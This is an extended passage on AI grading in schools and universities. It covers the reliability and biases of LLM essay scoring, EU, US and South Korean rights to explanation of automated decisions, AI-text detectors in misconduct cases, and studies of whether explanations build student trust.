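The evidence is mixed on whether AI marks are too sensitive to essay length. The University of Cambridge researchers found that they were for university essays, but *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model since superseded, was less sensitive to length than human markers on one large collection of essays. The correlation between length and mark was 0.47 for the model and 0.71 for the human markers. On another collection, ELLIPSE, the model was somewhat more sensitive to length than the human markers.

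The study suggests that on the first collection the model kept more closely to the mark scheme, while people confused length with quality. The correlations don't establish this, because longer essays are often better, and random errors in the model's marks would also weaken their correlation with length. A tester could settle the question by padding some essays and marking them again.

A clearer problem was that the models tended to mark lower than people did. On ELLIPSE, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes marked essays more than 1.5 points too low on a five-point scale. A rationale wouldn't reveal this, because any essay has enough weaknesses to justify a slightly lower mark.

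Students' writing style can also be a sign of their background, such as their first language. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a test of whether style alone changes the marks a model gives in maths, programming and essay tasks when it has no information about the student. The maths and programming tasks are the most useful, since a correct proof in awkward English is still correct. Style may properly count towards an essay's mark, so a fair penalty is much harder to set there. Huang and colleagues found that the direction for spelling and punctuation raised marks more than any other. This suggests, but does not prove, that their models gave a lot of weight to surface features, which would disadvantage students writing in a second language.

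### Marking the same work again

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) separates agreement (whether a model's marks match a human expert's) from consistency (whether the model gives the same work the same mark again). *iRULER* (2026) measured both on 640 essays by learners of English. Its model marked each essay five times, always picking the most likely next word, and the total typically varied by only 1.7 points out of 100. On scales where 1 is perfect, consistency was 0.95 and agreement with experts was 0.68. A student who asked this system for a re-mark would nearly always get about the same mark, even if the first one was wrong.

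A model's output varies more when the software picks words at random. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) repeated the marking of 291 criteria five times with three open models that newer releases have since replaced. InternVL3 gave identical marks each time for 49.8% of the criteria, Qwen2.5-VL for 41.9% and Pixtral for 36.4%. Marks typically varied by only about a quarter to a third of a mark per criterion, which matters mainly to students near a grade boundary.

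Averaging several runs reduces the noise in a model's scores. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used the average of ten model scores for each written response in its experiment. For 83% of the responses, the highest and lowest scores were less than 1.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The other 17% varied by at least that much, so a school that used a model to mark each piece of work only once would give some students marks that were noticeably too high or too low by chance.

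Noise can also make feedback look more effective than it is. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the same grader's highest and lowest scores for one project were on average 6 percentage points apart. Language models wrote the projects and revised them between rounds of grading. About half of the changes in score after a revision were no larger than the grader's noise. A student who follows a model's advice and gains three points may therefore not have improved her work.

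Consistent marking doesn't make an exam reliable. *Explain Your Code* (2026) studied an AI examiner that questions students about programs they have submitted. Re-marking 50 transcripts five times each usually changed the score little, although six varied by 6 to 12 points. But when the same students sat two such exams, the correlation between their scores was only 0.313. Some students may have understood one program better than the other, but the examiner also words its questions differently each time.

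Marks can change for reasons unrelated to chance or the student's work. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that models marked software engineering assignments differently when earlier marking was still in the conversation. A student's mark could therefore depend on whose work the teacher pasted in before hers. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added a short instruction to be a strict grader, which made 14 of 17 open models too inaccurate to use on two computer science exams. Three of them stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit, one of which was "never give partial credit", caused most of the damage.

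### Quotations and rubric items

Schools can ask a model to quote the student's text in support of each comment. Noor's teacher can check in seconds whether a quotation is genuine and whether it supports the comment. A genuine quotation doesn't prove that the passage affected the mark, but requiring the model to collect quotations before scoring may reduce the effect of irrelevant factors on the mark.

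Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small models, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Zephyr and Mistral families, with seven to nine billion parameters. All of them have been superseded, and they judged summaries of documents rather than students' work. In most of the experiments, a model compared two paraphrases of equal quality, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers swapped the labels after the first verdict and asked again. In a separate test, they padded one of the summaries with redundant text. They gave the models three sets of instructions:

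| Instructions to the model | Verdicts that changed after the labels did | Increase in verdicts for the padded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a short explanation | 76–85% | 4–11 percentage points |
| Judge by four criteria, then give a verdict | 76–82% | 9–14 percentage points |
| Write notes with quotations, then score from those notes only | 5–22% | 0–2 percentage points |

Some of the changed verdicts are less significant than they seem, because neither summary was better and models with the simplest instructions almost never called a tie. Their first verdicts were therefore arbitrary and easy to reverse. More surprisingly, criteria alone didn't help, and made the models more vulnerable to padding. A criterion such as completeness may seem to justify choosing the longer text. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so an exam board should repeat the test on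 real scripts before relying on quotations. The board can also remove names, previous marks and other labels from what it sends to the model, which takes almost no effort.

Exam boards are working on similar methods. Researchers from King's College London, the University of Cambridge and the English exam board AQA developed EDIT, a training method that finds the steps where a model's marking goes wrong and revises them using a checklist based on the rubric. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EDIT* that each judgement should rest on the mark scheme and evidence from the student's answer. They report that, on two collections of real marking in several subjects, models trained this way did better than those trained by standard methods.

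Marking by rubric item also limits how far one bad judgement can spread. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test divides writing into separate qualities and lets a language model's score count towards only one of them, so an error in that score can't affect the others. This protection comes from how Duolingo combines the scores, and a single model that marks every item of a rubric in one reply doesn't provide it. Its marks may reflect little more than one overall impression. A school could request each mark separately and give the model only that criterion, but it would still have to test whether a change in grammar affected the mark for evidence.

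### Logs and second markers

To reproduce a disputed mark from a language model, a school needs the essay, the model version, the full instructions, any earlier conversation, the sampling settings and the random draw. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) recommends keeping model versions, prompt histories and records of human review for AI-written test questions, and the same records would be useful for marking. If Noor's log showed that her teacher had added "never give partial credit" to the instructions, that would explain her mark better than any rationale from the model. Logs are less useful once a company withdraws the version the school used, because nobody can then run the disputed essay again.

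Human re-marking is the most direct remedy for a wrong mark, and it works even if the model's stated reasons don't reflect how it chose the mark. The second marker should read the essay before seeing the model's mark and reasons, since tutors can come to rely too much on well-written reasons. Schools that can't re-mark everything could have the model mark each essay several times and send the essays whose marks vary most to a person. That would catch unstable marks but miss mistakes the model makes every time, so some of the essays for re-marking should be chosen at random.

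### Reasons that a person can check

A rationale can be useful as a justification, meaning a reason why the mark is right, even if it fails as an explanation of the model. "The essay gives no evidence that closure would harm children" is a claim about Noor's essay. Her teacher can check the claim against the essay, and can check in the mark scheme whether missing evidence should lose two marks. Neither check requires knowledge of the network. If the claim is false, Noor has something specific to dispute, which she wouldn't have with only a 3.

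A language model's rationale for a mark can help a student contest that mark only if it is specific enough to be wrong. "Could be developed further" is true of nearly every essay, so it gives a student nothing to contest. The rationale also has to refer to the published mark scheme, and someone with the power to change the mark has to check it. The school should present the rationale to students as a case for the mark, not as an account of how the model reached its decision.

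Checking rationales one at a time will miss some kinds of unfairness. Suppose Noor and a classmate hand in essays with equally weak evidence, and the model gives her a 3 and him a 4. The model cites weak evidence in her rationale and clear structure in his. Both comments are true, and a teacher who checked either one would probably approve the mark. The teacher would notice the difference only by reading the two essays side by side, and would need many such pairs to find out whether the model regularly marks students like Noor more harshly.

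## What the law requires and how students can appeal

A student in the European Union can demand an explanation of some decisions that a computer makes about her without human involvement. The EU's AI Act will add a right that also covers decisions made with human involvement, but probably not before December 2027. Neither right is likely to help a student whose university accuses her of submitting an AI-written essay. She has to rely on the university's appeal procedure and, if that fails, on an outside complaints body or a court.

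These routes give students different kinds of explanation. An explanation under data protection law covers the logic of an automated decision. Under the AI Act, the company that makes a system must inform the school, and the school must tell the student what part the system played. In a misconduct case, the student mainly needs to see the evidence against her.

### Meaningful information about the logic

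The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Articles 13 and 14 list what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets them ask for information later. If the organisation makes fully automated decisions with serious effects, all three articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding.

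The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice how much more the firm had to tell her.

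The judges held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result in her case. The firm had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, briefly and clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a list of every step would not be enough, and the firm could not refuse to explain because the calculation was complex.

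This standard is stricter than several of the academic definitions of explainability. A college that published the full code of its neural network would fail it, because a student couldn't understand the code. A college would also fail it by telling a student that her essay lacked evidence when the system had actually responded to length. The GDPR also requires schools to use particularly clear and plain language in information addressed to a child.

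The Court also suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as the one about Leo's two extra quizzes. It would be accurate, but Leo still wouldn't know whether it was reasonable for quizzes to count so much.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were a trade secret, and Austrian law generally gave people no right to see trade secrets. The Court rejected that blanket rule. An organisation that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under this procedure, a judge could at least have inspected the code behind Houston teachers' scores, which the school district itself never saw.

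A judge's inspection may not satisfy the person affected. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account. The Court of Justice did not make this list a minimum requirement. A student may therefore get an explanation she can understand but can't verify herself.

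### Decisions made solely by computer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision in a state exam would more likely rest on legislation, so the candidate's safeguards would depend on that legislation.

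If a teacher reads an essay and sets the mark herself, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if software suggested a mark first. It is less clear whether it applies when she approves 200 suggested marks without reading the essays. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By the same reasoning, a risk score could be an automated decision if a college almost always followed it, even if a member of staff formally approved each decision. A court would have to look at how the college used the score in practice.

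Suppose a clerk typed 40 instead of 70 for Ana's physics score. She could use the ordinary right of access to request a copy of the data the organisation holds about her, notice the error and have it corrected. This would help her more than an explanation of the model. The right applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so she doesn't need Article 22.

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use students' data is accountable for how it is used. This will usually be the school, university or exam board rather than its software supplier. The organisation must answer first to the student and then, if she complains, to the data protection authority or a court.

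### Which education systems are high-risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. Other uses are legal but "high-risk", which means that both the maker and the user of the system have extra duties. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which lists four uses in education:

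- deciding on admission or access, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or will be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Kieser and colleagues object that the Act also covers low-stakes learning tools. They write that all AI systems in education have to meet obligations such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, and that the cost may discourage schools from using adaptive learning platforms. They therefore want finer categories. "All" is an exaggeration, because timetabling software falls under none of the four listed uses. But their worry about tutoring programs has a basis in the text, because the Act lists steering a student's learning, and the outer loop of a tutoring program does this.

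The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) largely match what Kieser and colleagues asked for. The Commission distinguishes summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps students improve as they learn. It would classify as high-risk only systems that contribute to summative decisions, leaving out adaptive learning systems, intelligent tutors and platforms that track students' progress for teachers.

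This is a sensible policy but a strained reading of the Act. The Commission's draft lists the four uses but omits the words that cause the difficulty, which are those about steering a student's learning. Guidelines can't change legislation, so a court could still decide that a tutoring program is high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

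The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples on both sides of the line:

| System | High-risk in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
| Marks tests that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Yes |
| Watches exam candidates for signs of cheating | Yes |
| Writes progress reports that a teacher also uses for final grades | Yes |
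| Corrects a student's pronunciation, with no effect on grades | No |
| Averages the grades a teacher has already given | No |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | No |

The progress reports would probably not be high-risk if teachers used them only to plan lessons, because the classification depends largely on how a system is used.

Early-warning systems may fall outside the Act's four categories. If a system only prompts a counsellor to talk to a pupil, a school could describe it as a platform for tracking progress, and the Commission excludes such platforms. If the school used the score to place pupils in a remedial course, the rule on admission and assignment would probably apply. Nevada's GRAD score determines how much money schools receive, so a similar score in Europe might fall outside all four categories. Kieser and colleagues worry that the Act covers too many harmless tools, but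 it may also miss some of the risk scores that most need explaining.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. These exemptions don't apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. One of the Commission's examples seems to conflict with this condition. A supervisor who suspects a candidate of cheating in an online test has an AI system analyse the candidate's keystrokes and mouse movements. The system reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission treats the system as exempt because it improves on the supervisor's finished work. But judging a candidate's honesty from keystrokes and mouse movements looks like profiling, and the report could turn a vague suspicion into a formal charge.

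### Three duties under the AI Act

The Act calls the company that develops a system its *provider* and the institution that uses it the *deployer*. The provider of a scoring engine must design it so that an exam board can interpret the output and use it properly. It must also supply instructions covering the engine's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and arrangements for human oversight. The provider owes this information to the exam board but has no duty to explain a particular mark to a candidate.

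The exam board, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must follow the instructions, monitor the engine and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The authority requirement matters most for teachers who approve a machine's output, because it means they must be able to overrule it.

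Article 86 gives a candidate the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right covers decisions in which a person took part.

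The exam board might satisfy Article 86 by telling her, "The engine gave your essay 3 out of 6, an examiner read it and agreed, and you missed the grade by one mark." She would then know the procedure but little about why the engine gave her a 3. The Court interpreted a differently worded law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and judges may not read as much into Article 86. The article also gives her no right to a new mark. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that makes organisations comply with the Act, but it doesn't re-mark essays.

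A school can unintentionally become a provider under the Act. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to mark final exams, it may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and the school then takes on a provider's duties. Few schools could meet these duties, because they would have to document and test a system that someone else built.

### When the European rules apply

The duties for high-risk education systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

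Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter of the Act and the amendment did not change its starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the four education uses high-risk has been postponed. The amended Act also applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system that a student can encounter in December 2026 falls into this group. A court might apply Article 86 despite these obstacles, but students cannot safely rely on it today.

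Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that a company that has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). That should cover many state schools, but a private university could perhaps use an unchanged scoring engine indefinitely. Much will depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

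### The United States and South Korea

American students have no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. A federal privacy law called FERPA lets parents inspect their child's education records, ask the school to correct inaccurate ones, and have a hearing if it refuses. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college. A risk score in a student's file is probably an education record, but the formula behind it probably isn't. Students can use FERPA to challenge a grade that was recorded wrongly, but not to argue that they deserved a better one. The federal education department enforces the law, and the Supreme Court decided in 2002 that individuals can't sue under it.

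State schools and universities also have to follow the Constitution. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a school must tell a pupil facing suspension what the charge is. If she denies it, the school has to explain its evidence and let her give her side. This rule helps a student accused on the basis of software output, because she is entitled to hear the evidence explained and to respond. Private universities aren't bound by this rule, so their students rely mainly on contract law and the university's published procedures.

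Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but delayed it before it took effect. In 2026 legislators replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. An organisation that uses automated decision-making software in an important decision, including one on access to education, will have to notify the person affected. If the decision is unfavourable, the organisation will also have to describe the software's role and let the person correct wrong data and request human review. The state attorney general will enforce the law. The law seems to cover a rejected college applicant more clearly than a student who is unhappy with an essay mark.

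South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes the evaluation of pupils in nursery, primary and secondary education, but not university marking. Companies that offer high-impact AI must be able to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. The science ministry oversees these companies and can investigate them. The Act also states as a principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation. However, a company could argue that explaining a large neural network is not technically feasible, which gives it more room to avoid giving an explanation than the EU judges gave Dun & Bradstreet.

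| Law | Who must answer | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The institution that controls the data | The student, then a data protection authority or court |
| AI Act, provider's duties | The company that makes the system | The institution and the market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The institution that uses the system | The student |
| FERPA | The school or university | The parent or adult student, and the federal education department |
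| Colorado, from 2027 | The organisation that uses the software | The person affected and the state attorney general |
| South Korea | The company that offers the AI product | The science ministry and, in principle, the person affected |

### What a detector score shows

These laws often give little help to students accused of using AI to write an essay. The European Commission doesn't mention AI-text detectors in its examples. It leaves out plagiarism checks on homework because students do the work unsupervised, and the same reasoning would leave out a detector that a university runs on essays written at home. Article 22 of the GDPR rarely helps either, because a panel of people normally decides whether a student has cheated. The student could argue that the panel relied so heavily on the detector's score that the software made the decision, but she would have to persuade a court.

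A detector looks for statistical patterns that are more common in text from language models than in text from people. Turnitin's percentage is its estimate of how much of the essay AI wrote, so a score of 80% doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the student cheated.

Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays. The detector flags 80% of the essays written by AI and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The reliability of a flag then depends on how many students used AI:

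| Essays written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 16 | about 10 | 38% |

The detector is the same in both rows. A panel that knows only the detector's error rate can't work out how likely a flagged student is to have cheated, because nobody knows how many of the other students cheated.

Small error rates also add up. If a student writes 40 essays during her degree and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, she has about a one in three chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because a student whose natural style resembles AI text faces a higher risk with every essay. Researchers at Stanford University reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 essays written for an English test by non-native speakers. Companies have updated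 their detectors since then, and Turnitin's wasn't among the seven, but a university should find out how its own detector treats such students before it relies on the scores.

An AI detector also gives an accused student very little to check, because it has no source to show her. A plagiarism program shows the copied passage beside its source, so she and the panel can compare the two. A detector may highlight sentences, but the highlighting is output from the same model. A second detector doesn't prove the first one right, since it may rely on similar patterns and make the same mistakes. A score also can't establish whether she broke a rule, because some courses allow students to use AI for correcting grammar or translating. A low score doesn't prove her innocence either, since students can reword AI text until a detector misses it.

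### What universities have to prove

In a case reported early in 2026, a New York state court ruled against Adelphi University, a private institution that had disciplined a first-year student after Turnitin's detector attributed his essay to AI. The student denied it and produced results from other detectors that classified the essay as human writing. The judge found that the university's decision had no valid basis and ordered it to clear his record. New York courts usually apply a fairly lenient test to such decisions. They ask whether the university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision, rather than deciding for themselves whether the student cheated.

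In November 2024, a federal judge refused to order a Massachusetts school to change the grade of a pupil it had punished for using AI in a history project. Turnitin's AI detector had flagged his work, but the teachers had investigated further. The document's revision history showed that he had spent about 52 minutes on it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that didn't exist. This preliminary ruling about a school doesn't set a standard for universities, but it shows the kind of evidence that can support an accusation without the detector. Anyone could check whether the books existed, and the pupil could offer another explanation for the 52 minutes.

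Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. The university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation and immediately dropped any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025. Some students waited months with results missing from their transcripts, so even a successful defence can come too late for a job application.

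In England and Wales, a student who has exhausted her university's procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. It can examine whether the university followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision, and it can recommend a new hearing, but it can't re-mark her work. Its guidance puts the burden of proof on the university, which has to show that misconduct probably happened. The adjudicator is a forum in Bovens's sense, since universities have to justify themselves to it and it can publicly name those that ignore its recommendations.

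A university that takes this burden seriously would give the student the full detector report, the passages it considers suspicious and any other evidence before the hearing. It would also tell her which uses of AI the course had allowed. The panel should not include the person who made the accusation, and if it finds against her, it should be able to justify that decision without relying on the detector's score.

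Many universities also ask accused students for drafts, notes or the document's revision history. These can clear a student quickly, but a missing draft is weak evidence of guilt, because some people write in one sitting or don't keep old versions. A panel that treats missing drafts as proof of guilt is in effect making the student prove her innocence. If a student can't explain her own argument in an interview, the panel has good reason to be suspicious, but she may also do badly because she is nervous or wrote the essay months earlier.

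## Whether explanations increase trust

Schools and software companies often explain a system even when no law requires it, because they hope students and teachers will trust it more. In experiments, some explanations raised trust and others made no difference. In two studies of grading, students' trust depended heavily on how their grades compared with what they had expected.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

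Trust is an attitude. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) borrows a definition from research on websites, by which a person trusts a system if she confidently expects that it won't exploit her when she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. A student relies on a scoring engine if she accepts its mark without asking anyone to check it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, as *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) points out. An engine that marks accurately and fairly is trustworthy even if no student trusts it.

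People sometimes rely on systems they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but asked the AI more often, because it was available at 2 am and they didn't have to worry about looking stupid. Eight self-reports are too few to show how common this is. But if students choose whom to ask based on convenience and fear of embarrassment, an explanation could change how much they trust AI without changing how much they use it.

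Greater trust is beneficial only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a scoring engine marks 5 essays in every 100 wrongly, and 20 of every 100 students ask a teacher to check their mark. If students can't tell which marks are wrong, these checks will catch one error on average. If the school then adds a reassuring message and only 10 students ask, the teacher has half as many essays to check, but one more student in every 200 keeps a wrong mark. With an engine that marks 30 essays in every 100 wrongly, the same message would reduce the errors caught from six to three, so three more students in every 100 would keep a wrong mark.

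A better explanation would help students with wrong marks notice the errors. Those students would trust the engine less and the others might trust it more, so average trust could stay the same. In an experiment that measured only the average, the explanation would appear to have failed. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, similarly argue that readable models can create distrust as well as trust, and that they are valuable because users can tell which is right.

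### Telling students how accurate a grader is

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 155 students on an introductory programming course at an American university. The students read short pieces of code and explained in plain English what each did. A grader built on GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, marked their answers and gave written advice on improving them.

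The 74 students in the control group knew only that an AI was marking their work. The other 81 first read a statement saying that the developers had used real student answers, that the grader was about as accurate as human markers, that it looked at the overall meaning of an answer rather than searching for keywords, and that it was occasionally wrong. These students had to answer questions on the statement before they could start. Beside each exercise, they also saw how many past answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how often it had been right.

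Afterwards, both groups rated statements on a scale from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra information had no effect.

| Statement | Told about the grader | Not told | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.027 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.083 |
| I like this grader | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
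| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| I would rather wait a week for a human's feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

The students who read the statement thought the grader was more accurate, but they were no more willing to let it grade their exams. The difference in perceived accuracy was about a third of a standard deviation, which Orgill and colleagues call large but most researchers would call small to moderate. They also compared the groups on nine questions. If the statement had no effect and the questions were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The accuracy result is more credible than that suggests, because belief in the grader's accuracy was one of the things the researchers had set out to change. However, they had told these students that the grader was accurate shortly before asking them to judge its accuracy.

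Orgill and colleagues say they aimed to give students a view into the black box, but the extra information was mostly about performance and included no reasons for individual marks. The written advice may have included some reasons, but both groups received it, so the experiment can't show whether it affected trust.

Performance figures are useful if they are reliable, but the researchers required only 20 test answers per exercise. If a grader gets 17 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 64% to 95%. The students could at least see the number of answers and allow for this uncertainty, whereas most companies provide less information.

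The two groups may have been equally willing to use the grader in exams because they already knew they could appeal to staff about marks from the course's usual automatic grader. Staff also checked that grader's marks in exams. Orgill and colleagues suggest that students may accept an imperfect grader if someone can correct its mistakes. If so, the appeal procedure made students willing to accept the grader, which is what people expect explanations to do. But the researchers didn't vary the procedure, so this is only a guess.

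Students can also trust a grader too much. Orgill and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Li and others in which the grader harmed learning when it accepted wrong answers, because students were less likely to suspect a mistake in their favour. A statement that makes a grader seem more accurate might make this worse. In another study they cite, students who used an automatic grader scored 11% higher on their proofs than students without it, yet only about half were satisfied with it. These students may have trusted the grader too little.

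### Students who expected a better grade

Kizilcec's experiment began with a dispute in a university class. Some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others, and the affected students complained. The instructor calmed them by promising to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when they saw the original grades beside the corrected ones.

Kizilcec tested the same sequence on an online course in which students graded one another's essays and needed good grades for a certificate. A statistical procedure adjusted each grade for harsh or careless markers. It used expectation-maximisation, the algorithm that developers also use to fit Bayesian knowledge tracing. Each of 103 students saw one of three messages, chosen at random:

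- *Low transparency* (39 students) gave the grade and said it came from the student's peers.
- *Medium transparency* (34 students) added that the software had adjusted the grade for the peers' bias and accuracy, and named the algorithm.
- *High transparency* (30 students) also showed the individual peer grades and how the software had adjusted them.

The students had already graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted a student as disappointed if her own grade was more than two points above the one she received. On a scale from 0 to 6, average trust was:

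| Message | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium transparency | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High transparency | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, trust was higher when the message explained the procedure, but lower again when it also included the raw grades. Among the others, trust was highest with no explanation. These patterns largely cancelled out. Average trust was roughly 3.6 with no explanation, 3.7 with the procedure and 3.3 with the raw grades added, and transparency had no significant effect overall. If Kizilcec hadn't asked students to grade themselves first, the study would probably have reported that explanations made no difference.

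The well-known rise and fall in trust among disappointed students is based on very few people. The published statistics imply about 20 in the low group and 15 in the high group. Kizilcec compared disappointed students with others who saw the same message, but reports no direct test between messages. If half the medium group were disappointed, the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the drop to 2.77 would meet it. In the study's favour, Kizilcec had predicted this pattern from the dispute in the class.

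The measure of trust also mixes different things, averaging students' answers to four questions: how well they understood the calculation, how fair the grading was, how accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. An explanation can raise the first answer simply by being clear. Students in the medium group reported understanding the system better than those in the high group, so part of the difference in "trust" is a difference in understanding.

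Kizilcec concludes that designers should offer transparency that is "not too little and not too much". This is good advice for keeping students calm, but it implies that the message is at fault when they lose trust. Suppose three classmates gave a student's essay 9, 6 and 3 out of 10. Only the raw grades in the message could reveal this disagreement, and she would be right to trust the result less after seeing them. Atf and Lewis distinguish *trust enforcement*, which means selecting information to make people trust a system, from *trust empowerment*, which means giving them what they need to decide for themselves. Hiding the three grades because they cause distrust would be trust enforcement.

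Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, also found that expectations mattered when software itself scored the essays. They gave some students a general explanation of how the system worked and others a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation, but the gap between the grade a student had predicted and the grade she got had a large influence. The accuracy result is compatible with Orgill and colleagues' finding, since students can believe that a grader is usually right without trusting the grade it gave them.

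### Real and empty explanations

Younger students responded to explanations in a small experiment with nothing at stake. *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert, 2022) reports a study of 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 who used Wiski, a maths website that recommends exercises. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more.

Twelve pupils saw a real explanation, with a statement that the exercise matched their current level, an estimate of how many attempts they would need, and a chart of how many attempts similar pupils had taken. Another 12 saw a placebo, with only a statement that the site recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining 13 got no explanation.

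The researchers measured trust in two ways. The first was a single question about whether pupils trusted the recommendations, and real explanations made no significant difference to the answers. The second was the average of three scores: one for pupils' beliefs about the site's competence, goodwill and honesty, one for their intention to return, and one for how transparent they found the site. Pupils given real explanations scored higher on this measure than those given placebo explanations or none. A randomly chosen pupil who got real explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen pupil who got none about 76% of the time.

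Ooge and colleagues take this as a sign that one question can't capture something as complicated as trust. That may be right, but their broader measure favours explanations by design. A third of it is perceived transparency, on which the real explanation had its largest effect, and which had almost no correlation with pupils' answers to the single question about trust. A pupil's trust score therefore rises if she sees an explanation and agrees that she has seen one. But the explanation also raised pupils' opinion of the site's competence, so this overlap can't account for the whole effect.

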